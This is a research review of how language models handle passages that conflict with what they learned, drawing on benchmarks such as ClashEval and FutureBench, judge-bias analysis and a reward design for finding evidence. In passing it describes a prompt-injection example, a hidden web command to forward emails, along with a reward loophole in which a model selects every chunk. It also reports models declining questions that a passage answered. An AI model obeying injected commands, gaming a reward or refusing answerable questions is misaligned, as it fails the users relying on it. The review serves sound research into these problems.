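All nine models scored significantly lower on the invented versions when the answer depended on the replaced details. On questions that required inference, scores typically fell by around 10 points, and the largest drop was 15.7. On arithmetic, six models dropped by 4.7 to 7.2 points. This comparison is cleaner than the one between CofCA and HotpotQA because the questions and the structure of each text stayed the same.

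When a model got an invented version wrong, it rarely gave the answer from the real article. This is unsurprising, since the invented names would seldom call up a specific memory, but it affects how to interpret other tests. Suppose a model scores 90% on true passages, 80% on invented ones and 75% on passages that contradict famous facts. Ten points of the 15-point gap between the first and last would come from lost familiarity, and at most five from the model overriding the passage with what it remembers, though the whole gap is often attributed to conflict.

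### How a biased judge creates a conflict effect

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, included all three kinds of material in one experiment. The task was to turn data triples, like those in ConFiQA, into sentences. The triples came from questions that native speakers had written about Czech and Slovak topics. A program created the counterfactual version by replacing subjects and objects with real ones of the same type, and the fictional version by replacing them with invented ones.

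This gave 2,847 inputs of one to nine triples each. Nine open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 122 billion parameters, expressed each input in one or a few sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a related language with about 25,000 speakers. They produced more than 100,000 texts, too many for people to grade, so a language model rated each text's faithfulness to its triples from 1 to 5.

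Kochelka and colleagues graded 648 texts themselves to check the judges. They used 540 to refine the judge's instructions and held back 108. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with their grades but cost too much to run on everything, so they chose Kimi K3 as the best compromise. The table reports agreement as weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The penalty is the average score for factual inputs minus the average for matching counterfactual ones.

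| Judge | Agreement, 540 texts | Agreement, 108 held-back texts | Counterfactual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 0.177 |

Under Kimi K3, the average was 4.49 for factual inputs, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. The effect is statistically significant but only about one percent of the scale. Language mattered far more, with the small models averaging 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian.

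DeepSeek found a penalty more than three times as large in exactly the same texts, so the extra penalty can't come from the models that wrote them. If $f$ is the average faithfulness that careful human graders would assign and $b$ is the average amount by which the judge's scores exceed theirs, then

$$\text{measured penalty} = (f_{\text{factual}} - f_{\text{counterfactual}}) + (b_{\text{factual}} - b_{\text{counterfactual}})$$

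Suppose every text is perfectly faithful, so the first bracket is zero. If the judge wrongly counts a false date in the input as the writer's error and deducts one point from 18% of the counterfactual texts, the measured penalty is 0.18. Overall agreement with humans would still look good, because the judge would score every factual text and 82% of the counterfactual ones correctly.

Sun and colleagues report an example of GPT-4o making this kind of mistake as a judge. A passage recommended honey with vinegar, sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. The question was whether a toothache can be treated at home without a dentist, and the reference answer was yes. The tested model repeated the passage's advice, including its statement that home treatment usually works, but GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Across 50 such answers, agreement between GPT-4o and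 a human grader was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two humans.

Even Kimi K3 had a bias in the same direction. On the texts that people had also graded, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual inputs but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty it measured. The bias can't just be subtracted, because the graded texts were not a random sample, but it is large enough to account for the whole effect. Kochelka and colleagues therefore treat the conflict effect in their data as small and hard to separate from the judge's bias.

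Some overrides were real. When a triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, on the grounds that Kryl had not yet been born.

The small average penalty is not a reliable guide to question answering, because rewording data is an easier test. To reword a triple, the model only has to copy the given value into a sentence. A question prompts the model to recall a value, and the model may also have to find the answer among distractors or combine it with other facts. Sun and colleagues' copying task, the closest of their five tasks to rewording, also showed almost no effect of conflict.

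The facts were also obscure, and a model can't override a passage with a fact it never learned. When asked to sort the inputs into factual, fictional and counterfactual, the best model was right 54.2% of the time and the small ones about a third of the time, roughly what guessing would give. But weak memory is probably not the whole explanation, since the large models averaged 4.92 on inputs they classed as counterfactual and 4.94 on those they classed as factual.

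### The same models with reasoning on and off

Users can turn the reasoning trace on or off in many recent models, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. The results so far conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

Reasoning most clearly helps models locate evidence. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) gave a Qwen and a Gemma model long lists of records and asked for the one at a particular position. With reasoning on, Qwen's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 97.7% and Gemma's from 26.3% to 78.0%. When the models had to count the records in a category, Qwen improved from 32.3% to 96.0% and Gemma from 30.3% to 61.7%. The runs with and without reasoning also differed in their instructions and in how much the models could write, so the reasoning trace may not account for all of the improvement. Nothing in the task conflicted with the models'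 memory.

Reasoning did less well when the model should have declined to answer. Zhang and colleagues found that ten of twelve Qwen models answered without evidence more often with reasoning on. The ability to find an answer may also help a model make one up when the text has none.

Reasoning made hardly any difference on invented articles. Tighidet and colleagues tested two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, one trained to write long reasoning traces and one trained as an ordinary assistant. On questions that required reasoning, the reasoning version scored 8.1 points lower with invented articles than with real ones, and the ordinary assistant scored 7.8 points lower. Because the two versions were trained differently, this comparison is less controlled than turning reasoning on and off in the same model.

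Reasoning also does not reliably help a model recognize a bad source. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models respond to the way a source presents its methods. On the paper's index, a plausible description of methods had an effect of 0.24 on Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and 0.11 with it off. Reasoning changed the effect only slightly for three Claude models, raising it in two and lowering it in the third. With or without reasoning, all four models treated sources with impossible statistics almost exactly like sources with valid ones.

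Jeripity Venkata made the comparison closest to context-memory conflict, running Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning on and off. On the obscure questions, each model saw the same false document twice, once as a source the user had found and once with a prompt to rely on its own knowledge. Gemini reversed its answer between the two on 13 questions with reasoning on and 10 with it off, while Claude did so on 7 and 10. These differences are small and in opposite directions, and they reflect sensitivity to the prompt more than faithfulness.

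The models wrote nearly the same text for the user even when their answers differed. In one example, the false document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude, with reasoning off, partly accepted this claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Both times it wrote that Seki was an astronomer, co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. Across all eight configurations, texts that led to opposite answers were nearly as similar to each other (0.784 on a scale where 1 is identical) as texts that led to the same answer (0.817).

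Turning on reasoning helps a model find more of the information in a long context. There is no comparable evidence that reasoning makes a model follow the context when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, or decline to answer when the model finds nothing.

### Evidence that is implied rather than stated

A text can support an answer without stating it. If someone asks "Are you coming to dinner?" and the reply is "I have an early flight", the answer is probably no. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) compared models on such inferences with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B scored 17.5 points higher on indirect answers and 9.9 points higher on naturally occurring presuppositions, which are the things a sentence takes for granted.

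Reasoning had the opposite effect on some common words. "Some of the tests failed" normally suggests that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be logically true if they all had. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning made such implied meanings less common for "some", "or", or both. The literal reading may be safer for a contract, but in ordinary conversation it can lose part of what the speaker meant.

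Longer inferences are harder for models. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 people who each talk to an assistant for six months. One user likes Socratic philosophical discussion, but comes to prefer direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. The user mentions the new job but not the new preference. Later the user asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to choose among five replies, one of which suits the old preference.

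The histories average about 163,000 tokens. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% that guessing would give. Models can score below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history, so the most tempting reply is usually wrong.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average. When they erred on a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking evenly among the four wrong replies. Failure to update is therefore a consistent but modest part of the difficulty, and the models also struggled with preferences that had never changed. Reasoning did not remove the problem, as OpenAI's reasoning models still chose the outdated reply in 28.7%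 of their errors, compared with 29.9% for its other models.

In a smaller experiment that better isolates the inference, Li and colleagues kept only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, a median of about 5,300 tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history, so finding the conversations was not the obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, but GPT-6 Astra still got about half of the questions wrong.

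Some of those errors may be reasonable, since a new chief executive could still enjoy Socratic discussion. To check whether the intended preference followed from the life event, Li and colleagues showed three people 60 cases, each with the old preference and five possible new ones. A majority picked the intended preference in 86.7% of cases, and all three did in 70.0%. However, the people chose among short descriptions of preferences, while the models had to recognize preferences in full replies.

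Models can also miss changes that the user does state. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested a model on dialogues in which a user replaces one preference with another, such as jazz with rock. The model's accuracy on the current preference fell from 47.1% after one change to 31.7% after six. In dialogues with a single change, the model was right in 88 of 120 cases, but in only 25 of 120 when the user later remarked that they were "still thinking about" the old choice. A human reader might also take that remark as a sign of second thoughts.

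None of these preference errors is parametric override, because the context contains both the old value and the evidence for the new one. But they can look like it in use, since the assistant gives an answer that was once right and the text that should have changed it has no effect.

### Where override is likely in recent models

There is most reason to expect a model to override a passage when the question is about a well-known fact and the passage is absurd or breaks an obvious constraint, such as an album released before its singer was born. The risk rises when the model has to infer or combine facts, and when the prompt leaves it unclear whether the passage or the model's knowledge should prevail. The risk is low when the fact is obscure, the false detail is plausible, and the task is to copy or reword the text. With plausible passages, models may more often follow the text when they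 shouldn't, as GPT-5.2 did after being told to use its own knowledge.

Model size and recency don't reliably predict whether a model stays faithful to a passage. Large models were the most faithful when rewording triples, yet GPT-5.2 had the widest gap on Sun and colleagues' context-only task. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, were tested on implied changes of preference rather than false facts, so their failures are evidence that they miss inferences but little evidence of how often they override a passage.

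## Experiments with false passages, and whether a model should follow them

Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer either only from a passage or only from its own knowledge, so the instruction determined which answer was right. Users often give no such instruction, and researchers disagree about what a model should do in that case when a passage contradicts its own knowledge.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should follow a false passage. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took a passage about the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show and replaced the headliner's name, Lady Gaga, with "Bosco". They asked who performed and counted "Bosco" as the right answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) grade answers against the real world in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, so they would count "Bosco" as an error.

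| Answer | If the model should follow the text | If the model should weigh the text against its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Bosco | right | wrong |
| Lady Gaga | wrong | right |
| I don't know | wrong | wrong |

### The case for following the text

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for a model to follow the text. First, its memory may be wrong or out of date. In their example, a passage names Elon Musk as the chief executive of Twitter, and GPT-3.5 still answers "Jack Dorsey". Second, many tasks are about the document itself. If a company uses a model to extract facts from reports, a remembered fact that isn't in the report is an error even if it is true. The same applies to questions about a novel or a contract with unusual terms. The person who supplied the text may know more than the model, or may not care whether the text is true. FaithEval's counterfactual questions also treat the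 answer given in the text as correct.

Zhou and colleagues also devised prompts to make models more faithful in this sense. Their *opinion-based* prompt presents the passage as a statement by a man called Bob, and asks who performed the show "in Bob's opinion". People can often answer a factual question from memory, but to report Bob's opinion they have to attend to what he said. Bi and colleagues later compared this kind of prompt with Context-DPO.

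The main test used text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and only questions that it could answer correctly without a passage. With an ordinary prompt, its memorization ratio on altered passages was 35.2%. The Bob wording cut this to 11.0%, and adding an instruction to read the passage cut it further, to 9.1%.

Worked examples in the prompt had a larger effect. With the ordinary wording, examples that used true passages raised the ratio to 53.3%, perhaps because the model could have answered those examples from memory, while examples that used false passages lowered it to 7.0%. The ratio fell to 3.0% when Zhou and colleagues also added the Bob wording and the instruction. On unaltered passages, the prompts reduced accuracy only slightly. Without examples, the share of replies containing the right answer fell from 92.1% to 90.5%.

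The same wording made the model more likely to decline to answer when the documents didn't contain an answer. On a small set of questions about recent news, it declined 30.6% of the unanswerable ones with the ordinary prompt and 87.8% with the Bob wording and the instruction. It still answered every answerable question correctly.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that all of this depends on the passage being reliable. They don't address erroneous passages, so their results don't show that a model should believe whatever a search engine returns.

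Recent work often keeps the same preference for the context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls giving priority to the context "usually desirable" when a prompt introduces new facts. Other researchers build this preference into how a model picks its words. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) describes one such method, *context-aware decoding*, which compares the model's predictions with and without the passage and favors words that the passage made more likely.

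### The case for weighing the text against what the model knows

In a search product, the user usually hasn't chosen the text. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) cite Google's AI summaries, which included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned satirical or mistaken pages. Huang and colleagues also list outdated pages and deliberate disinformation as hazards. The user wants a true answer, so a model that could have answered correctly without the page serves the user badly by repeating its error.

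*ClashEval* measures how well models choose between a document's answer and their own. It has 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. The researchers changed the answer in each source document by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. They also looked at cases in which the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, because a model could score well on a test made only of false documents by ignoring them all.

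GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both from 2024, were about equally easy to correct, but Claude Opus was much harder to mislead. When only the document was right, each model gave the document's answer about 90% of the time. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o switched to the document's false answer in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%.

Whether weighing the text beats simply following it depends on how often the text is right. Suppose that a passage and a model's memory disagree, that one of them is right, and that the passage is right with probability $q$. A model that always follows the passage is right with probability $q$. Claude Opus kept its own answer in 58.5% of the cases where only that answer was right, so its chance of being right is

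$$0.901\,q + 0.585\,(1-q)$$

This is greater than $q$ when $q$ is below about 0.86. For GPT-4o, the break-even point is about 0.77. If a source is right in 95% of disagreements, both models would do better by always following it. *ClashEval* can't be used to estimate the real value of $q$, because its documents contain far more errors than ordinary ones.

Models were also better at rejecting large errors than plausible ones. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg in the medical reference. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg with the correct one. When an altered document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it rejected that figure but returned to its original wrong answer of 20 mg. When the document gave 45 mg, a plausible overdose, GPT-4o accepted it.

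The models also switched to the document's answer less often when they were confident in their own. The effect was largest for one kind of question, where a 10-point rise in the probability of the model's own answer went with a 4.5-point fall in how often it followed the document. The researchers used this to choose automatically between the model's answer and the document's, by comparing how confident the model was in each relative to its usual level. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it kept a wrong answer when the document was correct about four times as often as before.

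Huang and colleagues call the goal *situated faithfulness*, by which they mean answering correctly whether the context is right or wrong. They ask each question twice, with a true passage and with a false one, and average the two accuracies:

$$SF = \frac{Acc_{\text{true}} + Acc_{\text{false}}}{2}$$

A model that always follows the passage scores about 50%. A model can't get the right answer from a false passage, so if it can answer a share $p$ of the questions without the passage, its highest expected score is $(1+p)/2$.

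One study used six sets of questions, including one with false passages taken from real Reddit posts. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4o was right 84.1% of the time with no passage and 12.5% of the time with a misleading post. Across all six sets, it scored 53.9% with an ordinary prompt, close to what it would score by always following the passage. The highest score it could have reached was 85.4%. The best prompting method, which warned the model that the text might be wrong and let it judge which source to trust, added 24.2 points.

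The warning lowered accuracy with true passages on questions about recent or changing facts. In one version, GPT-4o mini first answered from memory and from the passage separately, then reasoned about which answer to keep. On a set with many such questions, its accuracy rose from 2.3% to 47.0% with false passages but fell from 96.3% to 82.7% with true ones.

Huang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B, a smaller model that gained little from the prompts. They had it write arguments for both sources and trained it to prefer whichever argument reached the true answer. Its average score rose from 53.5% to 62.4%. Their method uses direct preference optimization, as Context-DPO does, but it can favor the opposite answer. In one of their items, a false passage describes Richard Daley as mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years, but he was mayor of Chicago. Context-DPO would favor "Philadelphia", while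 their training favors "Chicago".

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) objects to any method that decides whether to favor the passage or the model's memory before seeing the question. It mainly criticizes AdaCAD, a form of context-aware decoding that favors the passage more strongly the more the passage changes the model's prediction. A false passage can change the prediction a great deal, so AdaCAD can favor the passage most strongly when the passage is wrong. On questions the model could answer without help, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong contexts, compared with 20% when the same model read the text without AdaCAD. The paper also objects to rules that always favor memory, since models know popular subjects well and obscure ones badly.

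### Asking for a check while giving the passage priority

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found that asking a model to check a passage first, so that it weighs the passage against its own knowledge, can make matters worse when the same prompt makes the passage the main basis for the answer.

Lai and Huang started from 3,629 dated questions about news events. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length and style: one supporting the true answer, one supporting a planted false answer, and one leaving the question open. They also put the questions to each model without a passage, to find out which ones it could already answer correctly. They count the true answer as correct under every prompt, even a prompt to prefer the passage. *False-answer adoption* is the share of false passages for which the model gives the planted answer.

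The main comparison is between two prompts. *Baseline* lets the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and tells it to give the answer it believes is correct if they disagree. *Verify* tells it to check that the passage is sufficient, relevant, consistent and trustworthy. If the passage meets these criteria, the model should answer mainly from it, and otherwise it should decline. The model may also use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.

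One question is whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The answer is Xavier Becerra, but the false passage names Julian Castro. OpenAI's o4-mini answered "Becerra" with no passage and under Baseline, but "Castro" under Verify.

The table gives the change from Baseline to Verify for each model. The older events date from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' training data ended, and the newer ones from November 2024 to April 2026, after that point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available when Lai and Huang ran the older set.

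| Model | False answers adopted, older events (%) | Correct with true passages, older events (%) | False answers adopted, newer events (%) | Correct with true passages, newer events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 → 87.0 | 85.8 → 64.2 | 80.5 → 94.2 | 86.2 → 83.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 → 74.8 | 92.3 → 62.5 | 92.0 → 91.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 → 91.6 | 84.2 → 65.8 | 94.1 → 94.0 | 86.6 → 82.4 |
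| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 → 86.8 | 77.4 → 55.9 | 93.4 → 89.0 | 82.7 → 63.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 → 86.8 | 82.9 → 65.0 | 88.8 → 76.9 | 82.0 → 62.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 71.6 → 60.9 | 71.6 → 56.0 |

On older events, Verify raised false-answer adoption in all five models. o4-mini switched to the planted answer on 976 questions and away from it on only six. The increase was larger on questions that a model had answered correctly with no passage. o4-mini's adoption rate there rose from 21.9% to about 82%, so Verify mostly replaced answers that the model could get right on its own.

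Verify may have failed because of the kind of check it requests. A fluent false news story can be relevant, detailed and consistent, and Verify never tells the model to work out its own answer and compare it with the passage. In a follow-up, Lai and Huang took 31 questions on newer events where Verify had displaced a correct answer from o4-mini. They asked the model to state what it knew and assess whether the passage agreed before answering. It still gave the false answer in 27 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict. One of the 31 questions, which may have been especially easy to check, concerned the end of Microsoft's support for Windows 10. Support ended on 14 October 2025, but the false passage gave the date as October 2028.

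How bad these results look depends partly on whether a model should follow the text or the facts. If it should follow the text, many of the answers adopted from false passages could count as obedience, since Verify puts the passage first. The losses on true passages are harder to excuse. GPT-5.1's accuracy there fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, and in 97.5% of the cases where it lost a correct answer, it declined to answer a question that the passage was meant to settle, which is wrong under either standard.

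Some questions produced both errors. When asked which caucus the politicians Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in 2021, o4-mini answered "America First Caucus" under Baseline, whichever passage it saw. Under Verify, it declined to answer when given the true passage and answered "Freedom First Caucus" when given the false one.

These models are no longer the newest, as GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025 and models such as GPT-6 Astra have since appeared. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92.0% of its labels on a sample of 200, but no person checked the labels.

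### Separating the check from the priority rule

Unlike Baseline, Verify asks for a check and gives the passage priority. To separate these two changes, Lai and Huang added a *Passage-first* prompt, which gives the passage priority without asking for a check, and a *Soft* prompt, which asks the model to weigh the passage and prefer its own knowledge if the passage seems wrong. They ran all four prompts on 902 of the newer questions. The table shows false-answer adoption for three of the five models.

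| Prompt | Which source has priority | Check requested | o4-mini (%) | GPT-5.1 (%) | Llama 4 Maverick (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Model's knowledge | No | 82.3 | 93.6 | 90.7 |
| Passage-first | Passage | No | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Verify | Passage | Yes | 95.6 | 92.8 | 79.2 |
| Soft | Model's knowledge | Weigh both | 69.0 | 92.7 | 92.0 |

Passage-first raised adoption above Baseline in all five models, by 1.9 to 15.1 points. Verify lowered it from the Passage-first level in all five, by 1.8 to 17.5 points. The harmful part of Verify therefore seems to be the priority it gives the passage, while its request for a check seems to help somewhat. Verify's net effect depends on which change is larger. For o4-mini, adoption rose 15.1 points with Passage-first and fell only 1.8 from there with Verify. For Llama 4 Maverick, it rose 6.0 points and then fell 17.5.

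This separation is incomplete. Passage-first lets the model fall back on its own knowledge when the passage is inadequate, while Verify tells it to decline, so some of the apparent benefit of checking may come from the instruction to decline. The prompts also differ in wording, and *Memory vs. Context?* reports that rephrasing a question, or even adding unrelated prose, can change how much a model relies on memory. Lai and Huang also did not run Passage-first on the older events, so their results don't show how much of o4-mini's jump from 33.9% to 87.0% comes from priority alone.

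The newer events also test something different, because the models usually had no remembered answer to set against the false one. With no passage, they answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of those questions correctly. Following a plausible news story about an unfamiliar event is reasonable by either standard. Verify lowered adoption for three models on these events, but mainly because they declined more often. In the 247 cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving a planted answer, it declined 243 times and gave the true answer four times. It also declined 290 questions that it had answered correctly from true passages under Baseline.

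### Warning the model that a passage may mislead

Lai and Huang's most successful prompt, *Adversarial-Aware*, warns the model that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells it to trust its own knowledge if the two conflict. On older events, this prompt led the models to recover most of the correct answers they had lost under Verify. GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of 552 and o4-mini recovered 611 of 707. Across all five models, the share ranged from 82.5% to 98.9%.

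Recovering those answers is fairly easy, because the models had already given them under Baseline. But Adversarial-Aware also improved on Baseline. On questions GPT-5.1 could answer without help, adoption fell from 33.1% to 12.9%. For all five models, accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point.

The warning helped less when the model had little knowledge of its own. On the 902 newer questions, o4-mini adopted 75.2% of the planted answers with the warning, compared with 82.3% under Baseline and 95.6% under Verify. With true passages, the warning lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points from Baseline, as did Verify. A related prompt, which told the model to settle on its own answer before reading the passage, did no better than Baseline, with 84.1% adoption.

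The warning could do more harm in other settings. Most of these questions concern facts that don't change, such as whom a president nominated in a given month. If the question is who runs a company now, the model's memory may be outdated and the passage right, as in Zhou and colleagues' Twitter example. Telling the model that a contradicting passage is probably wrong would then favor the outdated answer.

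### When nobody has said which source should win

OpenAI's published rules address the related question of whose instructions a model should obey. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An early version of the Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, says that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs are untrusted data by default, and that the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. This rule covers a web page with a hidden command to forward someone's emails, but not whether the model should believe a web page that gives the maximum dose of olanzapine as 45 mg.

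The chain of command does help when someone has stated a preference. If a developer tells a model to answer only from the company's manual, or a user asks what happens in a novel, following the text is part of following the instruction. Without a stated preference, the model has to infer what the person wants. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. That could help a model tell a question about a novel from a question about the world, but because the guidance is about what people want, a model could follow it and still misjudge whether a passage is true.

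In ordinary conversation, a model can often meet both standards by replying that the passage names Bosco but Lady Gaga headlined the real show. Most of the experiments don't allow such a reply. The *FutureBench* prompts, for example, tell the model to output only its final answer, without explanation. Part of the dispute therefore comes from tests that accept only one answer. Asking for both answers doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because conflict also lowered scores on Sun and colleagues' version of that task.

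## A theory of why answer-only rewards fail to teach a model to find evidence

A model can't weigh a passage against its own knowledge until it has found the passage, and reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, argue that such a reward barely teaches a model to find evidence when a question needs several passages at once. They prove a result about an idealized model, propose an extra reward for picking the right passages, and test it on three real models. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards for answers that can be checked.)

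### Selecting chunks and answering from them

Chen and colleagues cut the context $X$ into chunks and split the model's behavior into two steps. Given a question $Q$, the model selects a set of chunks $Z$ and then writes an answer $y$:

$$\pi(y, Z \mid X, Q) = \pi^{\text{select}}(Z \mid X, Q)\;\pi^{\text{answer}}(y \mid X, Q, Z)$$

The model lists the numbers of the chunks before it answers. One training question, about J. A. Mitchell's novel *The Last American*, asks why a people called the Mehrikans died out even though they had won a naval war against Europe. The reference list is chunks 3, 29, 59 and 61. These chunks describe, among other things, the battle, the greedy trade laws that led to it, and the climate and nervous diseases that cut the population from 90 million to under 12 million.

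Let $G$ be the set of needed chunks. The theory assumes that the average answer reward depends only on which of them the model has selected:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}} \mid Z] = \mu_0 + f(Z \cap G)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the average reward with none of the needed chunks. The function $f$ starts at zero and never falls as the model adds needed chunks, some of which may matter more than others. Chunks outside $G$ have no effect, so the theory leaves out any harm from distractors.

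### Why one needed chunk earns so little credit

Each chunk $j$ has an adjustable score $s_j$, and raising the score makes the model more likely to select the chunk. The learning signal is the rate at which the average reward rises with $s_j$. If it is close to zero, training hardly changes the score. Proposition 1 puts a ceiling on this signal for a needed chunk:

$$0 \le \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}}]}{\partial s_j} \le p_j(1-p_j)\;\bar\delta_j\;\Pr(\mathcal{E}_j)$$

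Here $p_j$ is the probability that the model selects the chunk, $\bar\delta_j$ is the most the chunk can add to the reward, and $\Pr(\mathcal{E}_j)$ is the probability that the model has also selected the other evidence that makes the chunk useful.

Suppose a question needs four chunks, and the reward is 1 if the model selects all four and 0 otherwise. If the model selects each chunk independently with probability 0.1, it selects the first three together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The signal for the fourth chunk is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.00009. Each additional required chunk would divide the signal by ten.

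The same problem arises with GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question, because most groups contain no right answer. A single response selects all four chunks with probability 0.0001, so fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight would contain a success. In all the others, every advantage is zero. Chen and colleagues extend their proof to GRPO but leave out its division by the standard deviation. That step would make one success among eight count about three times as much, far too little to offset a factor of 1,000.

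### Adding a reward for each correct chunk

The proposed remedy is to pay the model a reward $\alpha_k$ for each needed chunk $k$ that it selects, whether or not it finds the others. Proposition 2 gives the new signal:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{total}}]}{\partial s_j} = \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}}]}{\partial s_j} + \alpha_j\, p_j(1-p_j) + \sum_{k \ne j} \alpha_k \operatorname{Cov}(z_k, z_j)$$

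where $z_j$ is 1 if the model selects chunk $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The middle term does not depend on the other chunks. The sum at the end is positive if the model tends to select needed chunks together, and zero if it selects them independently.

In the four-chunk example, a reward of 1 per chunk adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the signal, for a total of 0.09009, about 1,000 times the answer-only signal. This advantage shrinks as the model gets better at selecting chunks.

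| Probability of selecting each chunk | Signal from the answer reward | Signal from the chunk reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00009 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.066 | 0.09 |

The theory therefore describes a problem with getting started, since a model that already finds most of the evidence can learn from the answer reward alone.

### Keeping the model from selecting everything

A reward for recall alone, meaning the share of needed chunks that the model selects, would have an easy exploit. The model could list every chunk in the document and get full marks. Chen and colleagues therefore use an F-score, which also counts precision, the share of selected chunks that are needed:

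$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

They set $\beta = 2$, which gives recall more weight, because one missing chunk can make a question unanswerable. They then tie most of the reward to the answer:

$$r_{\text{ctx}} = \eta F_\beta + (1-\eta)\, r_{\text{ans}} F_\beta$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, a model that selects the right chunks but answers wrongly gets a tenth of the evidence reward. The table shows the total reward, $r_{\text{ans}} + r_{\text{ctx}}$, for a document of 64 chunks, four of which are needed. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

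| Chunks selected | $F_2$ | Total, right answer | Total, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four needed | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| The four needed and four others | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.08 |
| Three of the four | 0.79 | 1.79 | 0.08 |
| One of the four | 0.29 | 1.29 | 0.03 |
| All 64 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| None of the four | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Selecting every chunk earns less reward than selecting a single correct one. But adding four unnecessary chunks lowers the reward less than leaving out one correct chunk, so the reward allows some distractors.

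Proposition 2 does not strictly cover this reward, because the F-score isn't a sum of separate rewards for each chunk. The part of the reward that doesn't depend on the answer is also small. As a rough guide, 0.1 shared among four chunks is 0.025 each, which in the earlier example gives a signal of about 0.002. That is 25 times the answer-only signal, much less than the factor of 1,000.

### Training on 46,000 synthetic questions

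Few datasets mark which passages in a long document are needed to answer a question, so Chen and colleagues made their own from books, scientific papers and code. They split each document, which ran from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, into 64 chunks and grouped chunks with similar meanings. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, then wrote questions from one group at a time and listed the chunks needed for each answer. The same model graded the results, and the researchers kept the best question for each document if it scored at least 9 out of 10.

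The labels are imperfect. The paper's explanation of the answer to the Mehrikan question uses chunks 29, 59 and 61, but the labels also include chunk 3, which describes the change in climate too. A model that left out chunk 3 would lose a fifth of its F-score, though it probably didn't need that chunk.

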